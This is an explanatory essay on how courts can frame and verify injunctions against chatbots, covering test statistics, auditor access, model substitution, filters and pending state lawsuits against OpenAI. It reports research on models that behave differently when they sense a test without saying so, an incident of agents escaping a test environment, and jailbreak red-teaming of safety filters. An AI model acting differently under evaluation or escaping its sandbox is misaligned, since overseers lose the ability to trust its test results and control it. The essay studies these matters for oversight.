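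Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test is not enough, because the model can stop mentioning tests and still behave differently in them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real work. They then resampled the written reasoning until none of it mentioned a test. One model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often.

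Researchers disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested distorts safety results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' mentions of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which changing the internal signal of this awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some kinds of misconduct more likely. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or deleting mentions of being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. These findings are compatible if the internal signal affects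 behavior more than the words do. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A company that trains in good faith on artificial crisis messages can still end up with a model that responds better to those messages than to real ones. For a court, it matters little whether the company intended this.

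### What each kind of access can establish

A monitor can work from outside queries, from logs of real use, or from the model's weights and training records.

| Access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | that a forbidden reply is possible; the violation rate for the monitor's own requests | the violation rate in real use; whether the company changed the weights or added a filter |
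| Logs of real use | how often violations occurred, and after what kind of request | how the next version will behave; how many violations the search of the logs missed |
| Weights and training records | what the company trained on; whether the behavior returns after more training or in other settings | how often users encounter the behavior |

Logs contain requests from real users, which the model is less likely to class as tests. If a monitor draws 10,000 relevant conversations at random from the logs and finds no violation, the 0.03% limit applies to actual use during the period they cover. But relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a monitor would have to go through 20 million random messages to find 10,000 such messages. In practice, a program has to pick them out, and the monitor can check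 the program by hiding known examples among the messages.

Access to a model's weights probably helps little in measuring its violation rate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, from more queries and from more computing power. In one task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people on average, more queries and computing power helped considerably. Seeing inside the model hardly helped, because the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A violation rate is also an average over outputs, so the same is probably true of it.

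Inside access matters more if the developer might be cheating. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at spotting the swap, however many queries they made. They did better when they could also see the model's raw scores and internal activations. Goyal and colleagues used very small models with five inputs for both tasks, so the effects would differ in size for a chatbot.

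Inspecting the activations can also reveal changes that don't show in the answers. In Kaplan's reasoning model, the internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, even while the answers looked normal. But such readings are hard to turn into proof. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognize when large language models were lying. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. More access sometimes lowered the second score. A monitor can therefore use a suspicious reading to decide where to test next, but should treat a normal reading as only weak evidence of compliance.

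In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of a model and mostly accept what the company tells them. They can find glaring failures but would miss deliberate concealment. At the second, they work for months, interview staff, read internal documents and repeat some of the company's tests, which exposes carelessness and selective reporting. The third adds full access over several years. The fourth is meant to withstand active deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible today. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the first level would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the third and fourth several million dollars a year.

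Actual investigations can fall well short of this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but a judge can order a company to produce more, so a court-appointed monitor could have much more power than an invited auditor.

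### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

A test can show compliance only if it is run on the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider might, intentionally or not, serve something other than the model it names, such as a smaller model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned variant. Ordinary updates can also change the model behind a name. Kaplan cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

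A monitor with the weights can easily check whether two files match by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file that will almost certainly differ if even one weight does. A match shows that the company handed over the file it said it would, but not that it uses the same file to answer users.

To check that a service is running the tested model, the monitor has to compare the replies users get with the ones that model would give. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how to do this when the monitor has the model's weights. The monitor sends requests to the service, runs the tested model separately, and computes how likely that model was to produce each returned token. If the service uses another model, too many of the tokens will be improbable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different statistical test and reports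 that it can detect even the substitution of a compressed copy of the tested model.

Small amounts of substitution are hard to detect. If a provider sends a share s of requests to another model, the monitor needs about 3/s replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from that model. At 1%, that is 300 replies, and the monitor must still recognize the substituted reply, but a single short reply may not be enough to identify the model. Providers also choose their own system prompts and sampling settings, often without documenting them, and these choices change which tokens are probable, just as substitution does. ChatGPT's router may also legitimately send a sensitive message to a model that the monitor hasn't tested.

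Outsiders can't run such checks on most closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many methods assume access they don't have. A court could let the monitor run the comparison on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind in their second level. Hardware that certifies which weights it is running would give stronger proof, but they place it in their fourth level.

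### Practical limits

Neither xAI nor a monitor could legally test a system by requesting sexual images of children. A monitor could instead test a related behavior, such as whether the system will generate undressed images of adults who have agreed to the test. The results would be evidence about images of children only if the same safeguard blocks both. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. For tests that are crimes, that protection would probably have to come from a legislature, because a judge in a private lawsuit can't normally suspend the criminal law.

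Companies also resist giving access because they want to protect trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, since Goyal and colleagues point out that people have extracted training data and copied a model's abilities even through ordinary outside queries. But courts have long handled confidential documents by restricting who may see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These arrangements can protect the secrets of a company that cooperates, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse all access.

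Users' privacy is a better reason for caution. The conversations that matter most to the Raines' claim are those in which people describe wanting to die, and removing a name doesn't make a long personal conversation anonymous. A monitor could run its search program on the company's computers, export only the counts, and read a small sample under supervision. This exposes fewer people but makes the monitor more dependent on the program's accuracy. If the program misses 20% of violations at random, the upper limit on the violation rate after 10,000 tests with no violations found rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%. But if it misses all violations of one kind, such as slow encouragement over many weeks, it won't find them however large the sample is.

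Frequent updates require more testing. A company that changes its model every three weeks releases about 17 versions a year, and the limit of 3/n applies to each version separately, so ten thousand tests per version would come to 170,000 a year. Programs can run most of these tests, but people would still have to review the doubtful replies. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The monitor could give each version a smaller test that compares it with the last one. Kaplan's method can detect a change of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions, but it would not reveal a rise from one violation in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

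### Is statistical proof good enough?

Other fields accept statistical proof for life-and-death decisions. Regulators approve drugs that will harm some patients, using trials to estimate how many. Kaur recalls that early approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to larger trials with plans fixed in advance. Doctors and regulators still relied on trials, but recognized that a trial's size limits how strong a claim it can support. Civil courts also decide most cases on probabilities. If a judge rejected all statistical evidence, a company could not show that its fix works and would have to withdraw the product even if the fix were excellent.

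However, a drug regulator decides how much harm to tolerate, whereas a judge who forbids a reply tolerates none. A drug also stays the same after approval, and patients don't search for harmful ways to take it and share them online. When violations are rare, even many tests provide little evidence of improvement. Kaur calculates that if the original violation rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000, 100,000 tests without a violation could not double the odds that the company has halved the rate.

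Vehicle emissions are a closer comparison. The law sets a numerical limit, so a measurement can show that a car meets it. But in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognized the official test and cut emissions only during it. Outside researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring cars on the road. Regulators then relied more on measurements in real traffic. The equivalent for a chatbot is a search of the logs.

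Statistical proof therefore seems good enough for an effort standard, if the monitor writes new test questions for each round and checks the results against real use. It cannot prove compliance with an absolute ban, but it can help a judge decide whether to let a company switch a feature back on, because that decision depends on how much harm is likely. A limit of 3,000 violations a day might be acceptable if each one misstated where a campaign group gets its money, but it would be a reason to keep the feature off if each one encouraged a teenager to kill himself.

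## Orders whose fulfilment can be checked

A clerk could check in a minute whether OpenAI has locked a particular account. Checking whether ChatGPT has stopped encouraging self-harm takes thousands of test conversations, and even if none of them shows a violation, the test only gives an upper bound on the violation rate. A judge can therefore make an order much easier to check by requiring the company to take a specific step rather than achieve a result. But the company can take that step in full while the harm continues.

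| Form of order | What shows compliance | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an output | nothing in advance, though one forbidden reply proves a breach | rare replies that nobody reports | excessive refusals, or closing the service |
| Maximum violation rate | repeated tests with new requests | violations below the limit; tests unlike real use | testing every version |
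| Required safeguard | inspection of the running system | a safeguard that works badly | wrongly blocked requests, extra computing |
| Withdrawal of a feature | an attempt to use it | the same content by another route | every lawful use of the feature |
| Account block | the company's account records | a new account under another name | mistakes about one person |
| Deletion or retraining of a model | training records and a sworn statement | a new model that behaves the same way | a new training run |
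| Supervision by a monitor | the monitor's reports | problems the monitor misses | fees, and access to confidential material |

All of these forms have appeared in real orders or settlements, although few of those concerned chatbots.

### One locked account

On April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked until May 6, when the court was to decide on a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the man's ex-girlfriend had sued anonymously four days earlier. She alleges that the chatbot fueled his delusions about her and wrote false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

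OpenAI had suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued, so complying required almost no change. But the order barred OpenAI from restoring the account. According to her complaint, an automated system had deactivated it in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a member of the safety team restored it the next day. Kahn also gave OpenAI four days to hand over the man's chat logs, and compliance with that order is just as easy to check.

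The order doesn't change how ChatGPT treats anyone else, though, and the man could try to open another account or use another company's chatbot. Bloomberg Law reports that the woman also wants OpenAI to prevent diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people and to add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. A monitor would find these measures much harder to check, partly because a user can describe a real person without naming them.

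### Targets for Meta's housing ads

The clearest example of a maximum violation rate comes from advertising. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for deciding which Facebook users see a housing ad discriminated by race and sex, among other traits. They settled at once, and a federal court in New York adopted the settlement as its judgment. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, gave up one of its targeting tools and agreed to build a system that would even out who sees the ads.

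In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets for variance, the difference between the makeup of the audience eligible to see an ad and the makeup of the people who saw it. If women make up half of an ad's target audience but account for 65% of its views, the variance for sex is 15 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance for sex to 10 percentage points or less in 91.7% of housing ads with more than 300 views, and the variance for estimated race or ethnicity within the same limit in 81.0% of them. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, took on the job of verifying the figures, and the court kept its authority over the case until June 27, 2026.

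The settlement allowed the variance to exceed 10% in 8.3% of these ads for sex and in 19% for race or ethnicity. Such exact figures suggest that the parties based them on what Meta's system could achieve, not on how much discrimination the law permits.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system with real ads. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also found that the settlement's terms would let Meta reduce disparities by showing the ads less to everyone. A chatbot company could likewise meet a limit on violations by refusing more requests, so the order would also need to limit wrongful refusals.

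The order must also state who bears the risk of a wrong test result. Suppose the limit is one violation in 10,000 requests and the monitor requires 30,000 requests without a violation. A company whose true rate is half the limit would fail that test 78% of the time (1 − e^−1.5). If the monitor instead sends 300,000 requests and allows up to 20 violations, that company would pass about 92% of the time, and a company exactly at the limit would pass about 4% of the time. The larger test is therefore fairer to a company that meets the limit, and not much easier for other companies to pass.

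A numerical limit can also look like permission. An ad's audience can be more or less skewed, but few judges would sign an order that tolerates one reply in 10,000 urging a teenager to kill himself. A judge could keep the ban on such replies and use the limit only to decide what happens next, such as requiring the company to switch off a feature whenever test results exceed the limit.

Court supervision also costs money. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices and appointed a monitor for the company. Apple complained that he had billed it $138,432 for his first two weeks. That is small next to the cost of developing a leading AI model, but a start-up might struggle to pay it.

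### Guardrails against song lyrics

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 for training its model Claude on song lyrics and for reproducing them in Claude's replies. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the two sides (a stipulation) about the replies. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to future models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as it doesn't materially weaken them. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and then explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state that it won't.

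The stipulation avoids much of the trouble in TiVo, where the parties fought over whether new software still counted as the old product. It covers Anthropic's future models from the start and leaves the engineers free to redesign the safeguard. It's easy to check whether Anthropic has answered a complaint, but harder to establish whether a change has "materially" weakened the guardrails, because the stipulation sets no violation rate to compare with. The publishers would have been better placed to prove such a weakening if they had recorded how often the guardrails failed on a fixed set of requests in January 2025.

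The agreement doesn't settle what Anthropic may train on. The publishers had also asked for an order against training on their lyrics, but Lee refused it in March 2025, finding that they hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the scope of the ban was unclear. As in the Munich case against OpenAI, the complaints about outputs and training needed different orders, but here the publishers got only the one covering outputs.

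### Deleting a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has several times made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

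An order can require a company to delete a model because of where its training data came from, regardless of how the model behaves. Bogen and colleagues call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Because the company has to delete the whole file, compliance doesn't depend on what fine-tuning does inside the model. Training records show which models used the data. A sworn statement that they have been deleted can't rule out a forgotten or hidden copy, but a person who signs a false one risks prosecution for perjury.

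Deletion suits complaints about data. It would do little for the Raines, because a replacement that OpenAI trained on similar text could encourage a user in the same way. How much a company loses also depends heavily on the model. Everalbum lost a face recognition system that served one photo app, while OpenAI would lose a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that its customers use for thousands of other purposes. Bogen and colleagues think that erasing an entire model because one person asked to have his data deleted would probably go too far, even under European privacy law.

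In a case settled in 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. An inspector can check such a ban by looking at the equipment and software the shops run. The ban was workable because a pharmacy can operate without face recognition, whereas ChatGPT can't so easily do without conversations in which someone might mention suicide.

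### Filters compared with fine-tuning

A filter is a separate program, so a monitor can inspect it, test it on its own and check that it's running. It also stays in place when the company replaces the model's weights, although the new model may produce text that the filter wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so it gives the monitor no separate component to inspect.

The best public measurements concern attempts to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained two filters on them. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet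 with safety training alone, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added. The filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

Determined people could still get through. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a design that cut the extra computing to about 1%. A simple detector reads the model's internal activations in every conversation, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful filter. The system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, or about 500 in a million, compared with the 3,800 in a million that the first version added. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one high-risk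 weakness.

The drop from 86% to 4.4% with filters is a reduction of about 95%. OpenAI's 2025 retraining cut failures in difficult conversations about self-harm from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%. The two tests have almost nothing in common, so these figures don't show that filters are generally better. A filter can recognize a recipe for a nerve agent from the text alone, but a filter that reads one exchange at a time can't recognize encouragement that builds up over weeks, and a reply may be dangerous because of an earlier message. Filters should do best on lyrics, known false statements and images of undressed people, and worst on the kind of conversation the Raines describe.

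A developer can use both fine-tuning and a filter. If fine-tuning leaves a violation rate of one in 10,000 and the filter catches 95% of the remaining violations, the combined rate is one in 200,000, provided that the two fail independently. They often won't, since a request in unfamiliar slang, for example, may get past both for the same reason.

Another advantage of filters for a court is that most can be adjusted quickly. They produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a reply. If a monitor finds too many violations, the company can lower the threshold the same day, measure how many more harmless requests the system now refuses, and undo the change if the increase is too large. Fine-tuning has no single setting like this.

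Open-weight models, however, come without the filter, and Bogen and colleagues point out that people who build products on these models have to add such mechanisms to their own systems. A plaintiff would therefore need an order against each of them, and no order would help against someone who runs the model privately at home.

### What the states want from OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant, so an order could bind him personally. The state asked the court to make OpenAI comply with Florida's consumer protection law, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), an update from the privacy organization EPIC. An order containing only this requirement would give a monitor nothing specific to check. It would also probably violate Florida's rule on injunctions, which requires reasonable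 detail, much as federal Rule 65(d) does.

The motion for a temporary injunction that Florida filed on September 28 is more specific. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the state wants. OpenAI would have to

- stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent;
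- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and otherwise seeming human;
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the guardrails as coming from a third party. If an outside body had to approve them before OpenAI started training, a judge could easily check whether the body had approved them. How much the approval was worth would depend on who the body was and what standard it applied, so the judge would have to specify both in the order.

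Fine-tuning and a simple filter could come close to fully meeting the demand about first-person language, because a program can search for "I" and "me" and ignore quotations and fiction fairly well. But it's uncertain how much harm that would prevent, since a chatbot can flatter a user or confirm a delusion without using the word "I". The ban on prolonging conversations addresses the harm more directly but is much harder to test, because a follow-up question can be either helpful or a way to keep someone talking.

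Misleading claims are probably the easiest of these matters for a court to police. OpenAI writes its own advertising and its lawyers can read all of it before publication, whereas nobody reads ChatGPT's replies in advance. An order against such claims would not make ChatGPT safer, though it would make OpenAI more honest about it.

In its motion, Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly supported limits of this kind, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it when it likes. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves.

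The latest reported ruling, made in September before Florida filed its motion, decided only which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court after finding no federal jurisdiction over the state's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI deceptively called its products safe without good grounds. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, but each sued in its own courts. Counting Florida, courts in nine states could issue different orders about the same model. OpenAI could apply different filters or age rules in each state if it knew where its users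 were. But it would be unlikely to maintain nine sets of weights, so if the orders concerned the model itself, the strictest would in effect apply everywhere.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates and protect its users better. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. No accepted test could show this today, so in practice such an order would ban their development until a test exists.

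OpenAI answered that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, but conceded that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). By conceding this, OpenAI avoids the contradiction that hurt xAI in Amsterdam and makes an early argument for an effort standard.

Texas followed on October 23, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who is funding Paxton's Senate campaign. Paxton wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas, independent safety reviews and $10,000 for each violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). If every forbidden reply counted as a violation, 1,000 of them would cost OpenAI $10 million, but the number of replies might not matter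 if the violation were the misleading advertisement.

### Should reasonable best efforts be enough?

Bogen and colleagues propose that judges and regulators first decide what counts as reasonable best efforts in a given field, then accept imperfect results from a company that has made them. A company that then removed the specified training data and suppressed related outputs would not face massive fines if its model still produced something similar. Bogen and colleagues expect attention to shift to whether the developer took reasonable steps.

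Their main reason is that general-purpose technology can't be made to do "everything but X". They take this argument from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who calls the opposite belief the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. No simple change stops a PC from ever helping with fraud while leaving it able to do everything else, and they think the same is true of a generative model.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted imperfect suppression in 2019, when it considered how Google should remove links about a person from its search results. It required measures that effectively prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the person's name, or at least seriously discourage them from doing so. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a court could judge suppression in a model by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. That is a better criterion than the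 number of hours the engineers worked, because it measures how well the fix works.

The objection is that this standard rewards weak fixes. A company knows far more than the judge about which methods exist and what they cost, so it can present a cheap method as the best available. If every developer only fine-tunes, fine-tuning looks reasonable. A developer that invents something better raises the standard it will have to meet. A company could also spend money documenting its efforts instead of reducing the harm.

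The T.J. Hooper case of 1932 gives American courts a partial answer to whether a developer may rely on fine-tuning alone. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Under that reasoning, if an affordable filter would have caught most of the violations that remained after fine-tuning, a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors didn't use one either.

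Hand's answer depends on the judge learning that the better precaution exists, but a court can set a fixed payment for each violation without knowing this. Suppose fine-tuning costs a company $1 million a year and leaves 100 violations, while fine-tuning plus a filter costs $2 million and leaves five. If the company owes $20,000 per violation, fine-tuning alone costs it $3 million and the combination costs $2.1 million, so it will choose the combination without anyone telling it to. But if plaintiffs discover only one violation in ten, the totals are $1.2 million and $2.01 million, and fine-tuning alone is cheaper. The payments therefore work only if somebody finds the violations, and they give the company a reason not to look for them itself.

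The best-efforts proposal seems right about punishment but incomplete as a way to administer an order. It would be harsh to hold a company in contempt for a rare reply that no available method could have prevented. But a judge who excuses the company from contempt can still make it pay for the harm, report every violation it finds, and adopt a better method when one appears. Lowering the payment for violations the company reports itself would reduce its incentive to ignore them.

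### Free speech

Orders about what a chatbot says, or who may use it, may conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power over speech. Florida has already had this problem with social media. In August 2025, federal judge Mark Walker refused the state's request to keep children off Snapchat because the state law behind it was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). In an earlier ruling on the same law, the court emphasized that young people have their own rights to learn, watch films and play video games without their parents' permission (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*).

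The question remains open, however. In November 2025 a divided appeals court let Florida enforce the law while the appeal continued. The ChatGPT motion also differs from the Snapchat case in two ways, one helping each side. A chatbot talks to a child directly instead of passing on other people's words, but Florida wants the ban under a general consumer protection law, not one that the legislature wrote for the purpose.

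Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech in the constitutional sense. A mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

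If the replies count as speech, the wording of an order matters. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed as a suicidal woman online and urged people to kill themselves. In his case, the state's supreme court in 2014 struck down the parts of a law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, because they covered too much protected speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. An order that stopped ChatGPT from giving instructions for suicide would therefore be easier to defend than one that stopped it from encouraging suicide, even though encouragement is at the center of the Raines' complaint. The comparison isn't exact, because the Minnesota law was a criminal law that applied to everyone, while an injunction would bind one company after a court had found its product harmful.

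This objection is weaker the less an order concerns the content of replies. Kahn's order restricted one man's access for about three weeks because of specific allegations against him. Age checks affect everybody, including adults who don't want to identify themselves before asking about a medical or sexual problem.

### Judges and software design

A judge who requires particular steps also takes over part of the product's design. The US government's first dispute with Microsoft over its web browser shows how this can go wrong. In December 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop making computer manufacturers install Internet Explorer as a condition of getting Windows 95. Microsoft offered them either an outdated version of Windows or a version that lacked the browser's files and didn't work properly, and said the order required this. The government asked the judge to hold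 Microsoft in contempt, and the two sides then agreed on a simpler arrangement that let manufacturers hide the browser. In June 1998 an appeals court set the original order aside and warned against courts overseeing product design.

OpenAI could respond similarly to an order to remove self-harm from a language model. It could deliver a model that refuses to discuss grief, medicine or *Romeo and Juliet*, and say that it had done what the judge asked. A technical adviser could warn the judge of this beforehand, as one might have warned Jackson that Windows used the browser's files for other things.

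An order that sets a maximum violation rate lets the company choose the design, but testing compliance is expensive. It costs less to check for a required safeguard, but the judge has to choose the safeguard, and a good choice can soon become outdated. If a judge had ordered Anthropic in early 2025 to run the filters it had just described, the order would have locked in a design that Anthropic improved on within a year. The lyrics stipulation avoids this problem by letting Anthropic replace its guardrails with any others that work about as well.
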